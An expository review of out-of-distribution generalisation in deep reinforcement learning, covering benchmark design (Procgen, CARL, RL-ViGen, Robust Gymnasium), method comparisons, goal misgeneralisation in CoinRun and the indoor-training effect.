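*Data augmentation* changes the agent's images in ways that shouldn't affect the correct action, such as shifting or recolouring them. UCB-DrAC trains the policy and value estimates to stay the same when the image changes. Mixreg blends pairs of observations, while RAND-FM passes images through a layer with random weights. The table shows average scores from Raileanu and Fergus's comparison, with PPO's training and test scores each set to 100. It also includes PPG, which partly separates the training of policy and value and was developed for faster learning.

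| Method | Main change | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND-FM | Altered images | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| Mixreg | Blended observations | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| PLR | Choice of training levels | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | Altered images | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | Partly separate value training | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| IDAAC | Separate value network | 132.2 | 163.7 |

The effect of augmentation on test-level performance ranges from a 22% loss to a 40% gain. The researcher has to know which changes are harmless, since altering colours, for example, may remove information the agent needs.

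Subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the generalisation gap, because each column has its own baseline. If PPO scored 10 in training and 5 at test, IDAAC's average improvements would put its scores at about 13.2 and 8.2, and the gap would still be 5. PPG has the highest training score in the table and the second-highest test score, which shows that a method can raise test scores substantially by improving training.

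### Poor learning or poor generalisation?

Jiang and colleagues compared training and test scores across seven PPO-based methods. In many Procgen games, methods with higher training scores also had higher test scores, by almost the same amount. Agents in these games could still improve a great deal just by learning their training levels better. In other games the relationship was negative, but most of those games were either nearly solved or too hard for any of the methods.

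They also looked into why DQN does so much worse than PPO when it has to learn many levels. When they trained both on a single level in each of ten games, DQN was usually slightly faster, so slower learning of each level doesn't seem to be the reason. Telling DQN which level it was in, in case it couldn't tell, didn't improve its training performance, even though it could then have learned a separate set of values for each level. Predicting a distribution of returns did help, as one would expect if value overfitting was part of the problem, and better exploration helped more.

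These comparisons rule out some explanations for DQN, but they don't show how much each cause contributes to PPO's gap. Measuring that would require an experiment that varied the value network, exploration and relearning, separately and in combination, on the same training levels. The existing studies mostly change one at a time and use different games, level counts or base algorithms. Some remedies probably overlap. PLR and IDAAC may both work partly by making the policy less dependent on features that identify a level. If so, using them together would gain less than the sum of their separate improvements.

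## Designing tests outside the training distribution, 2018 to 2023

Procgen's training and test levels come from the same generator. A researcher who wants to test an agent outside its training distribution has to decide how the test environments should differ, and early studies each did this in their own way. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a common test. They took six simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah walk, and built three versions of each:

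- In the *deterministic* version, every physical parameter keeps its default value.
- In the *random* version, the simulator draws each parameter from a range around the default at the start of every episode.
- In the *extreme* version, it draws each parameter from just below or just above that range.

HalfCheetah's joint friction, for example, is 0.8 in the deterministic version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4 in the extreme version. Its motor power and torso density vary in the same way.

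Packer and colleagues trained agents on each version, tested them on all three, and summarized the nine results as three success rates. *Default* is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the deterministic version, and *Interpolation* is the same measure for the random version. *Extrapolation* is the geometric mean of the three results in which the test version is wider or more extreme than the training version.

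The Interpolation score comes from an IID test. The test is easy by Procgen's standards because the parameters are continuous and change with every episode, so an ordinary agent that trains for 15,000 episodes on the random version sees about 15,000 contexts.

The study compared two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, with two methods designed to help agents generalise. EPOpt, which aims for a robust policy, learned from all episodes for the first two thirds of training and then from only the worst 10%. RL², the only method whose agents have memory, adapts by keeping that memory between episodes. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks, in percent.

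| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

The main finding was that the standard algorithms mostly generalised better than the specialised ones. The exception was EPOpt with PPO, which beat plain PPO on both measures because of its results on the three tasks with continuous actions. Plain A2C still had the highest Extrapolation score.

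The low scores are weak evidence against the ideas behind EPOpt and RL², because several of these agents hardly learned the deterministic version either. If an agent can't balance the default pole, its scores don't show whether training on the worst cases helps with other poles. The results support using an ordinary algorithm trained on varied environments as a baseline for new methods.

### Which factor, which direction and how far

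In MountainCar, where a weak car must climb a hill, PPO scored 84 on Interpolation and 90 on Extrapolation. Packer and colleagues suspected that easy settings dominated the extreme version, and a map of the rewards supported this. Many of the extreme cars had a strong push and reached the top quickly. An environment can therefore be both further from the training range and easier.

The extreme version moves every parameter outside its training range at once. Each of HalfCheetah's three parameters can be below, inside or above its training range, which gives 27 combinations. Of these, 26 are outside the training distribution, but the extreme version covers only eight. A robot that fails only when friction is low would succeed in about half of the extreme environments, and so would a robot that fails only when its motors are too strong. Their scores would be the same, and neither score would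 show how the robot does when only one parameter has changed.

The designer also chooses how far the parameters move. Packer and colleagues picked the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the deterministic version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The resulting scores are useful for comparing methods, but PPO's 48% success rate doesn't measure how well it would cope with change in general.

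Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on the standard version of Pendulum, where the task is to swing a pendulum up and hold it there, and then tested it while multiplying one parameter at a time by values from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing the range of starting angles or starting speeds made almost no difference. Changing gravity, the pendulum's length or its maximum speed could make the agent fail. The task was hard when the maximum speed was below about 0.7 times the default, and abruptly became easier above that. Performance changed more gradually with length, and both very short and very long pendulums were hard. A researcher could therefore conclude that the same agent generalises well or badly out of distribution, depending on which of these tests they chose.

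Zhao and colleagues classify what can shift in a control task. They divide the system into the starting state, the sensors, the actuators and the physics of the environment. Each part can change systematically, as with a new camera, a worn motor or a heavier object. It can also become more or less noisy. This gives eight kinds of shift, each of which can vary in direction and size.

### Interpolation, combinations and extrapolation

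Kirk and colleagues offer a general scheme for *controllable* environments, in which the researcher can set the factors of variation directly. Each factor is an axis. If the warehouse robot trains with friction from 0.4 to 0.8 and loads from 0 to 50 kg, chosen independently, its training contexts come from a rectangle. The rectangle is *convex*, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Test contexts can lie inside the rectangle, outside its range on one axis, or outside its range on both.

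Linking the factors during training makes the training region non-convex, which allows another kind of test. In Kirk and colleagues' example, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The training contexts form an L, so the agent never trains on low friction and low gravity together. Testing it on such pairs measures *combinatorial interpolation*, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar values.

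The table shows their classification of five test contexts. The last column adds the warehouse robot's stopping distance from two metres per second, assuming that a gravity of 1 means Earth's gravity and that the robot brakes as hard as its grip allows. In training, this distance is always between 0.20 and 0.41 metres.

| Friction | Gravity | Type of test | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation | 0.41 m |
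| 0.5 | 0.9 | Combinatorial interpolation | 0.45 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation | 0.82 m |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation on friction | 2.04 m |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation on both | 0.12 m |

Kirk and colleagues also define combinatorial interpolation through the *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains all the training contexts, but their example doesn't fit this definition. The hull of the L is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, and both of their combinatorial test contexts add up to less. If combinatorial interpolation instead means familiar values in new combinations, it covers the whole square, which is twice as large as the triangle. A benchmark's designer should specify which of the two regions the test contexts come from, because the half of the square outside the triangle is further from the training contexts.

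Combining familiar values can also produce unfamiliar behaviour. Stopping distance depends on friction multiplied by gravity, so when both are 0.5, the robot needs twice the longest stopping distance it met in training. A friction of 1.25 and a gravity of 0.4 are both outside their training ranges, but the robot would stop in 0.41 metres, a common distance in training. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that gravity and pole length cancel in a similar way in CartPole. Agents that couldn't see the context did much better when those two varied together than when pole length varied with the time between control steps.

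The width of the training region matters too. In the thin L, the agent gets no evidence of how friction and gravity interact, because one of them is always 1. If each arm is a broad band, the agent sees some variation in both at once, which should make every kind of test easier.

A designer can also leave a gap in the training range of a single parameter, for instance by training on friction from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, then testing at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues count this as interpolation, although a friction of 0.5 has probability zero under the training distribution. Packer and colleagues used the same word for a test on exactly the training distribution, so two "interpolation" scores may measure different things.

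### Ordered and unordered factors

A value can lie between two others only if the factor's values have an order. Kirk and colleagues call factors with ordered values, such as friction or the number of obstacles in a room, *ordinal*. A *cardinal* factor, such as the game mode or the colour scheme, has unordered values, so a new value never lies between familiar ones. The agent can interpolate on a cardinal factor only when a familiar value appears in a new combination with the values of other factors.

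They expect tests to get harder in this order:

1. interpolation on an ordinal factor
2. familiar values of a cardinal factor in new combinations
3. extrapolation on an ordinal factor
4. new values of a cardinal factor.

Suppose a robot is trained on red crates, which are fragile, and blue crates, which are sturdy, and then encounters a green crate for the first time. Its training gives it no basis for deciding how to handle the green one. If the factor were ordinal instead of categorical like color, the robot could at least continue a trend.

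Kirk and colleagues also propose that tests get harder as more factors leave their training range, and easier as the agent trains on more contexts or a wider range, even if the test values remain outside it. They describe this ordering as partial, so it doesn't rank, for example, one factor far out of range against two slightly out. The proposal is based on reasoning, and extrapolation turned out to be easier in one case, MountainCar.

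They see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate, since training doesn't determine what the policy does at values absent from training. They think extrapolation will require something extra, such as knowledge from related tasks, a network designed around the expected kind of change, or adaptation during the test.

### Procedural and controllable benchmarks

Kirk and colleagues found 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation, and 21 of them used procedural generation. In a purely procedural environment, researchers can test whether an agent handles a particular new combination of objects only by labelling the generated levels or working with the generator's internals.

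Filtering the levels has limits. If 0.5% of levels contain a lift, finding one takes about 200 seeds on average. Finding a level with two independent features, each that rare, takes about 40,000 seeds, and someone has to write a program that recognises both features and keeps such levels out of the training set. This is why Kirk and colleagues think purely procedural benchmarks hold back research. A better score on such a benchmark shows that a method generalises better overall, but not which weakness it has fixed.

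Procedural benchmarks also have advantages. A benchmark with three adjustable parameters tests only three factors its designer thought of, and a method can do well simply because it suits those three. A generator varies layouts, objects and their combinations in more ways than anyone would list by hand. Kirk and colleagues accept that procedural generation is often the only good way to get a wide variety of states. It also gives researchers an exact training distribution and a practically unlimited supply of new levels, which makes the IID test straightforward.

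Kirk and colleagues recommend combining procedural generation with direct control over features of the environment. Obstacle Tower, a 3D tower-climbing game, generates its floor layouts but lets researchers control the visual features. In MiniHack, which is based on the dungeon game NetHack, researchers can specify any part of a level and let the generator fill in the rest. This combination allows paired tests, where an agent plays the same thousand layouts with the original lighting and with new lighting. Because everything else is the same, any systematic difference in score is due to the lighting.

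The available benchmarks also influence which shifts researchers study. Of the 55 environments, 42 vary the agent's starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics. Rearranging or recolouring objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. *CausalWorld* (2020), a robot manipulation benchmark, lets researchers set every variable in the environment. Kirk and colleagues considered it the only benchmark in their survey that made it easy to test all four kinds of variation at once.

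### CARL

CARL, a library by Benjamins and colleagues, adds explicit contexts to 20 existing environments. Most are physics simulations, but they also include Super Mario levels and an RNA design task. Researchers specify separate training and test distributions for each context feature, such as gravity, friction or limb mass, and choose whether the agent sees these values.

CARL has 145 features. About 91% are continuous and 99% affect the dynamics, but only 4% affect the reward. CARL is therefore well suited to testing changes in physics but much less suited to testing changes in goals.

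Benjamins and colleagues tested Kirk and colleagues' scheme on CartPole. They varied the pole's length and the time between control steps, and trained agents on combinations of the two that formed a full rectangle, a broad L or a thin L. Agents trained on the rectangle did fairly well inside it and in fairly large areas outside it. Agents were not reliable on new combinations, whether or not they could see the context (the pole length and step time). Unexpectedly, for long control steps, seeing the context helped most when agents had trained on the thin L, the least varied of the three regions.

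### Can one policy solve both environments?

A bad test score may mean that the agent lacked information it needed. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a benchmark should have at least one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Supervised learning usually meets this condition automatically. A brightened photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, so one classifier can label both versions correctly.

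In reinforcement learning, a test can easily depend on context that the agent can't observe. Many simulated robots observe only the position and speed of each joint. A policy without memory can't tell from these when gravity has changed, because acceleration isn't visible in a single instant. The policy's score on such a test partly reflects this missing information, which training can't supply.

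Irpan and Song's informal rule is to give the policy everything it needs to predict the best action, either by showing it the context or by letting it use its recent history. They cite a robotics experiment in which a network with memory, trained under varied physics, learned to encode the physical parameters in its internal state. When the reward changes, the agent usually needs some indication of its new goal.

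Memory doesn't satisfy the principle exactly, because the robot has to brake at least once before it can tell that a floor is slippery. A designer can estimate how much the missing information lowers the score by training two agents on the test distribution, one with a friction reading and one without. If they score 80 and 65, and both learned well, then probably no agent without the reading can gain the remaining 15 points or so.

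Irpan and Song discuss IID tests and acknowledge that a robust compromise may be good enough in practice. The principle matters at least as much when the test distribution differs from the training distribution, because a compromise that suits the training range may not suit the test range at all.

Satisfying the principle doesn't guarantee that training will lead to the right policy. Suppose that in training the loading dock is always at the north end and has a yellow sign, and in the test both are at the south end. Driving to the yellow sign is optimal in training and in the test, so the benchmark satisfies the principle. But driving north earns just as much reward in training, and an agent that learned to do that will fail the test.

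The test environments also have to be solvable. Benjamins and colleagues warn against settings such as negative gravity, which would make a robot float away from its goal. They add that milder changes can lower the best return any agent could achieve.

### How much of the loss comes from the shift?

An OOD test needs an IID test as a control. Suppose an agent averages a return of 90 on its training levels, 70 on fresh levels from the training distribution p, and 40 on levels from another distribution q. The agent loses 90 − 70 = 20 points because it trained on a limited sample, and 70 − 40 = 30 points when the distribution changes.

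The split helps researchers decide what to do next. Another agent might score 90, 88 and 40. It also loses 50 points in total, but training on more levels from p could reduce its sampling loss by at most 2 points. Researchers would do better to study how p and q differ.

However, the two parts aren't independent. With ten times as many training levels, the first agent might score 86, 85 and 60. The sampling loss would fall from 20 points to 1 and the shift loss from 30 to 25, because habits that depend on memorised levels can fail under both p and q. The split describes one trained agent and doesn't predict how much another kind of training would help.

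The 30 points also include any difference in difficulty between p and q. Benjamins and colleagues' optimality gap, the best achievable return minus the agent's own, can separate the two. If J\*(p) is the average of the best returns achievable in each context under p, and OG(p) is the agent's optimality gap there, then

J(π, p) − J(π, q) = [J\*(p) − J\*(q)] + [OG(q) − OG(p)].

Suppose the best achievable average return is 95 under p and 60 under q. The agent's optimality gap is then 25 under p and 20 under q, and the equation becomes 30 = 35 − 5. The agent is closer to the best achievable return after the shift, so the entire drop comes from q being harder. In MountainCar, the first bracket was probably negative, because many of the extreme cars were easier to drive.

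Researchers should test the same trained agents on p and q. If they train five agents, they can calculate both losses for each one and average each loss across the five. Comparing the p score of one set of agents with the q score of another would add the variation between training runs to the apparent effect of the shift.

### Tuning without the test set

Packer and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by testing each agent on the same version of the environment it had trained on. They therefore did not use the extreme version to tune agents trained on the random version.

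Tuning on p may miss the setting that works best under q. Suppose one learning rate gives an average return of 72 under p and 35 under q, while another gives 70 and 50. Tuning on p selects the first, but a researcher who looked at the q scores would be tempted to switch to the second.

Switching introduces the selection bias that also affects IID tests. With twenty equally good settings and a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average. Fresh levels from q remove this bias, but the researcher has still used q to design the agent. The new score shows how well the method does when someone can tune it for the shift in advance, but a robot's designers may not know which shift to expect.

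One solution is to tune on a third distribution. The warehouse robot could train on floors with friction from 0.4 to 0.8, use floors from 0.3 to 0.4 to choose the settings, and save floors from 0.1 to 0.3 for the final test. This works only if the settings that help with a small shift also help with a larger one.

Knowing the test can also influence which training environments designers choose. If the robot fails on slippery floors in earlier tests, its designers may widen the training range to include them. That is sensible if the robot will have to work on such floors, but they are then no longer outside the training distribution, so the designers will need a different test to find out how the robot handles conditions they didn't anticipate.

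## Results outside the training distribution, up to 2026

An agent that copes well with one kind of shift can fail under another. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) showed this for agents that learn from camera images. The benchmark covers robot arms, a robot hand, walking robots, driving and indoor navigation. Each agent trained in one fixed scene and was then tested, without further training, in scenes that differed in colours, lighting, camera position, layout or the robot's body. The study compared eight learning methods and used five random seeds for each task.

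### Colours, backgrounds and cameras

In three of the tasks, from the Adroit collection, a simulated hand has to open a door, use a hammer or turn a pen. The table shows average success rates, in percent, for four of the methods.

| Method | Training scene | New colours, hard | Moving background, hard | Moved camera, easy | Moved camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 71 | 16 |
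| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 73 | 51 |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 34 | 61 | 13 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1.2 | 61 | 22 |

The scores for the training scene are approximate. In their 2026 reanalysis, Wibowo and colleagues read them off the published learning curves with a digitising tool and averaged them over the last 10% of training.

PIE-G handles the hard colour changes best but succeeds only 16% of the time after a large camera movement. SGQN ranks first with the moved camera, well ahead of PIE-G, but does much worse than PIE-G with new colours. The ranking therefore depends on which change a benchmark tests.

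VRL3, which the other three methods build on in these tasks, never succeeded with new colours, even on the easy setting. It had seen only one set of colours, so nothing in its training discouraged it from relying on them. PIE-G uses the early layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. SGQN identifies the pixels that most affect its value predictions and learns to make the same predictions when the rest of the image is masked. Yuan and colleagues think this training makes SGQN more sensitive to the shapes and relative positions of objects, which would help when the camera moves. That is plausible, but comparing whole methods doesn't test whether this part of SGQN is responsible.

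The ranking also depends on the task. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the agent sees the road from the driver's seat. In the hardest weather and lighting, SRM had an average return of 45, compared with 22 for PIE-G and 6 for SGQN. SRM randomly removes coarse or fine detail from its training images, which seems to prepare it for fog-like or dark scenes. SGQN works less well when the picture is full of objects and doesn't include the vehicle the agent controls.

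Relative losses can be misleading. DrQ, another of the eight methods, lost only about 40% of its training return in the hardest weather, less than any other method. But its training return was about 38, compared with 92 for SRM, and SRM still scored almost twice as much as DrQ in the hardest weather. Yuan and colleagues suspect that DrQ chose much the same actions whatever it saw. Such an agent, like the robot that spins its wheels at random, earns a low return in training, so its return can't fall far when the environment changes.

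#### New roads and new bodies

None of the methods performed well when more than the visual appearance changed. Agents trained on highways were also tested on narrow roads, in tunnels and at roundabouts, where DrQ had the highest average return, 16. It is unclear how much of the drop in return comes from the roads, because the paper describes the weather in this test as heavy rain at sunset in one place and as the training weather in another.

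In another test, agents trained on one model of robot arm had to control two others. The controller kept the meaning of each action the same, but the new arms looked different and could respond differently to the same command. Wibowo and colleagues estimate that all seven methods in this test lost between 75% and 84% of their training return. Methods designed to ignore irrelevant changes in an image can't be expected to correct for an arm that moves differently.

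### Noise in sensors and motors

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with more than sixty tasks in which researchers can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. In one experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, a PPO agent trained and tested without noise had an average return of 5,751. The next table shows the results when the test added random noise at every step.

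| Noise added to | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 901 | 616 |
| Actions | 3,790 | 3,072 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduces the return by 84% when added to observations and by 34% when added to actions. This doesn't prove that the agent is more sensitive to noisy observations, because noise with the same standard deviation doesn't disturb observations and actions equally. A typical error of 0.10 is about six degrees in a joint angle, which is measured in radians, and a twentieth of the range in a motor command, which can vary from −1 to 1.

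Some of the loss may also be unavoidable, because noise hides information that any policy would need. Training an agent with the same noise gives a rough idea of how much can be avoided. Gu and colleagues found that returns fell more steeply when the agent had trained without noise, so training with noise avoids some of the loss.

Reward noise needs a different test, because a trained policy doesn't use the reward. Gu and colleagues added noise to the rewards during training and tested the agents without it. Agents trained with noise of 0.10 and 0.15 had average returns of 6,812 and 6,351, compared with 5,751 for the agent trained on clean rewards. Each agent was trained separately, so differences between training runs may explain part of the gain. Wibowo and colleagues draw no conclusion about statistical significance from any of these averages.

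Random noise is also a fairly mild test. In a task with a four-legged robot, Gu and colleagues gave a language model the current observation and reward and asked it to alter the observation within set limits. Its changes reduced the PPO agent's performance more than uniform random noise within the same limits. An agent's average score under random faults can therefore be a poor guide to its score against someone trying to make it fail.

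### Preparing for unfamiliar physics

Domain randomisation tries to anticipate the shift by varying properties such as mass and friction in the simulator during training. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used it to train an object detector on simulated images with random textures. They suggested that, with enough variety in the simulator, the network might process the real world as one more variation. The OOD problem would then become an IID problem, leaving the question of how many variations the agent must be trained on.

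However, a policy that can't observe the context and has no memory has to make a worse compromise when the training range is wider. If the warehouse robot also trains on floors with friction as low as 0.1, it has to start braking about two metres before the dock to stop in time on all of them, eight times the distance it needs on the driest floor.

A *context-aware* policy can avoid this compromise by adjusting to the context. The simplest version adds the context, such as friction, to the observations as an extra input. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a second network that takes the context as input and outputs the weights for part of the policy network, so the context can change how the policy processes an observation. This suits braking, for example, where the right distance depends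 on the square of the speed divided by friction, so friction changes how much the speed matters. In several simulated tasks, agents using this method generalised better than agents that used the context in simpler ways, and irrelevant context features harmed them less.

### Racing unfamiliar cars

Researchers often know the context in the simulator but not after deployment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* describes an algorithm, SPARC, that trains two policies together. The expert policy sees the context c, and a small network ψ turns it into a short code ψ(c). The adapter policy doesn't see c. Its own small network φ takes a history h of the last 50 observations and actions and learns to produce the same code by minimising

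(ψ(c) − φ(h))².

The adapter copies its other layers from the expert. It also controls the agent during training, so it can correct for errors in its estimates before the test. An earlier method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), trains the expert first, freezes it and then trains the adapter, so someone has to choose which version of the expert to freeze.

The main test used about 500 cars from the racing game Gran Turismo 7. An algorithm ranked them by how unusual their features were, including mass, size, weight distribution and drivetrain. The agents trained on the most ordinary 80% and were tested on the other 100 or so. For each agent, the table shows the percentage of these unfamiliar cars with which it finished a lap, and its average lap time as a ratio to that of the game's built-in driver. A car that didn't finish counts as a ratio of 2.

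| Agent | Information at test | Grand Valley, finished | Grand Valley, time ratio | Nürburgring, finished | Nürburgring, time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Current observation | 95.2% | 1.064 | 81.9% | 1.175 |
| History | Observation and history | 92.6% | 1.083 | 86.7% | 1.120 |
| RMA | Observation and history | 97.1% | 1.056 | 78.0% | 1.300 |
| SPARC | Observation and history | 98.1% | 1.049 | 89.0% | 1.120 |
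| Oracle | Observation and context | 90.9% | 1.135 | 89.6% | 1.118 |

On both tracks, SPARC finished with more cars than any other agent that was not given the context. Its lead in time ratio is less certain, because each result averages only three training runs and the differences from the next-best of these agents are within the reported standard errors.

The time ratio also mixes speed with reliability. Without the failures, the Grand Valley averages are about 1.03 for SPARC and 1.02 for the agent that sees only the current observation, so SPARC's lower overall ratio comes from finishing more laps. The extra cars it finished with were probably hard to drive, which would have raised its average time.

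The oracle is given the true context and was the fastest agent with familiar cars on all three tracks in the study, but it completed Grand Valley with fewer unfamiliar cars than any other agent. This may be because an unusual car gives the oracle's network input values for which it has learned no sensible response. A history of the car's movement may be closer to the training data, since a car with strange specifications can still handle like an ordinary one. The oracle also lacked a history, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

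A second experiment varied the engine power and mass of a single car. Training used values between 75% and 125% of the defaults, and the test extended both ranges to 50–150%. Outside the training region, SPARC finished laps in 99.9% of cases and RMA in 99.2%. Even the agent that saw only the current observation finished in 98.75%, so most of this extrapolation was easy. RMA had the most trouble with light, powerful cars.

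The least artificial shift was an update in which the game's developers changed the physics. When agents trained on the old version drove the unusual cars in the new one, the oracle failed to finish with about 10% of these cars and SPARC with fewer than 5%. The oracle's context described the car but not the update, while the history SPARC used could reflect both.

A history didn't help in every environment. In HalfCheetah with winds up to twice as strong as in training, SPARC's average return was 10,018, compared with 5,725 for the agent that saw only the current observation. In Walker2d, another simulated walking robot, SPARC averaged 2,528 and the current-observation agent 2,496, while an ordinary agent with a history averaged 1,535.

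### Tasks larger than any in training

A test can also keep the rules the same and make the task longer. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) uses the children's game "hot and cold" as an example. The agent moves up, down, left or right on an endless grid. It never sees its position, and only learns after each move whether it has got closer to the goal ("warm") or further away ("cold"). It always starts within three steps of the goal in training, but much further away in the test.

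An agent that treats every history as a separate situation will soon meet histories it wasn't trained on. With four moves and two possible responses, there are up to 8³ = 512 different histories after three moves and about 10¹⁸ after twenty, and no finite amount of training covers histories of every length. But a child can use the same few rules at any distance: keep going while the answers are warm and try another direction when they turn cold. Mustakim and Lehnert show that sorting all histories into eight *abstract states*, one for each direction of movement, is enough. Practice near the goal can cover all eight, and a longer game doesn't add any new ones.

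Their mathematics first bounds the loss of an agent without such an abstraction. Let d be the share of its time that the agent spends in histories it hasn't learned, with later steps given less weight by the discount factor γ. If it plays perfectly in all the others, its expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

d · V_max / (1 − γ),

where V_max is the largest possible return. For γ = 0.9 and non-negative rewards, this guarantees nothing once d reaches 10%, because the bound then equals V_max. The paper's main theorem covers test starts that never occurred in training. It splits the loss into an estimation error, which is smaller when the agent has fewer abstract states to learn, and an approximation error, which arises when the abstraction merges histories it should keep apart.

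The theorem explains how an agent can generalise to larger tasks if it already has a suitable abstraction. Mustakim and Lehnert leave to further research the question of how an agent could learn one from trial and error.

### When the agent runs past the coin

In CoinRun's standard levels, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent can earn the full reward either by looking for the coin or by running to the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past gaps and enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

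Testing on more levels from the ordinary CoinRun generator wouldn't have revealed the problem, because an agent that solves 98% of new levels would get the same score whether it had learned to reach the coin or to go to the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

The return is too coarse to identify this kind of failure. Suppose two agents each play 100 levels where the coin has been moved, and a coin is worth 10 points.

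| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the coin | 40 | 40 |
| Dies or runs out of time | 55 | 5 |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 5 | 55 |

Agents A and B both have an average return of 4. A has lost much of its ability to finish levels, while B finishes almost all of them but leaves most of the coins behind. More practice with jumps might help A but would not help B. To tell the two failures apart, researchers have to record how each episode ends or rescore the same episodes with a reward for reaching the end, which gives B a much higher score than A.

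Even collecting 40 coins doesn't prove that agent B was trying to collect them, because some lie on the route to the end. Researchers can check by making the coins invisible and counting how many of the coins' locations the agent passes through. If it still passes through about 40, seeing the coins has little influence on its route.

Alternatively, B may not recognise a coin away from the end wall, which would be a failure of perception. Researchers could test this by training a simple classifier to find the coin from the activity inside the agent's network. If the classifier succeeds, the network represents the coin's position but the policy makes little use of it.

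These measurements fit several descriptions of what B learned. "Go right", "reach the wall" and "get as far as possible from the start" all produce the same behaviour in ordinary levels. Telling them apart requires levels where they conflict, such as one where the character starts in the middle and can go either way.

### Is it best to train in the test environment?

Training under test conditions helped agents handle noise in HalfCheetah, and moving the coin in a few training levels helped in CoinRun. But in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found cases where agents did better if they trained in a different environment from the one they were tested in. The title refers to a tennis player who learns the basic strokes indoors, away from the wind, before playing a match outdoors.

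They built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout with different layouts, opponents and amounts of noise. To add noise, they took the probability p of each possible next state and replaced it with

(|S| · p + δ) / (|S| + Σδ),

where |S| is the number of states and δ is a small random number drawn anew before each game. This allows transitions that the ordinary game rules out, such as a ghost jumping across the maze. One agent trained in the noisy game and another in the clean one, and both took their test in the noisy game. The agents had 1,000 training games each, and the results are averages over 500 agents.

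In many variants, the agent trained in the clean game did better than the agent trained in the test environment. This also happened in some variants with more meaningful changes, for example when Pac-Man agents trained with ordinary ghosts were tested against teleporting ghosts. In other variants, such as one Pac-Man layout with randomly moving ghosts, the agent trained in the test environment did better.

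No policy can beat the best policy for the test environment, so an agent that trained there with enough time and exploration would do at least as well on average as one trained elsewhere. The result must therefore come from how the agents learned. Noise makes the outcome of each action less consistent, which can make it harder to learn which actions are good. Bono and colleagues report that the difference persisted after the learning curves had levelled off, so slow early learning doesn't seem to fully explain it.

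The paper also compares which state-action pairs the two agents had tried. In the variants where training in the test environment was better, the two agents' exploration had differed more. This makes sense for the agents in the main experiments, which use tables of Q-values and so learn nothing about pairs they never try. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, though, because the paper also reports positive correlations, 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong, between the difference in exploration and the clean-trained agent's advantage. As the paper defines these quantities, a positive correlation would mean that the clean-trained agent did better when exploration differed more.

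The study shows that matching the training environment to the test isn't always the best use of a limited number of training games. It used small games and tables of values, so it is weaker evidence for robots with neural networks. It also doesn't outweigh the HalfCheetah experiment, where agents trained without noise lost more of their return than agents trained with it.

### More variety or stronger assumptions?

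Tobin and colleagues' idea suggests that sufficiently varied training can make unfamiliar cases familiar. But Kirk and colleagues think that extrapolation requires more than ordinary training, and Yuan and colleagues recommend adding *inductive biases*, assumptions that make a method favour some solutions over others.

Varying the training environments works well when the designers know what will change and can simulate it. Moving the coin in a few training levels is enough to make running to the end a worse strategy than looking for the coin. But this prepares the agent for those particular changes. A designer who varied only the colours in Adroit would have no reason to expect the agent to handle a new camera position, and the designers of a racing agent can't train it on a physics update that doesn't exist yet.

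Covering every combination of factors is also impractical. An agent needs only a small fraction of them if it can handle each factor separately, but this assumes something about how the factors interact. The grid game has infinitely many possible histories, so an agent can do well at every distance only if it treats some histories alike.

Randomisation requires the designer to decide in advance which differences the agent should ignore. Random colours in the simulator, like recoloured training images, teach an agent that colour doesn't matter, which is harmful if only the red crates are fragile. A network designed to ignore colour would have the same problem.

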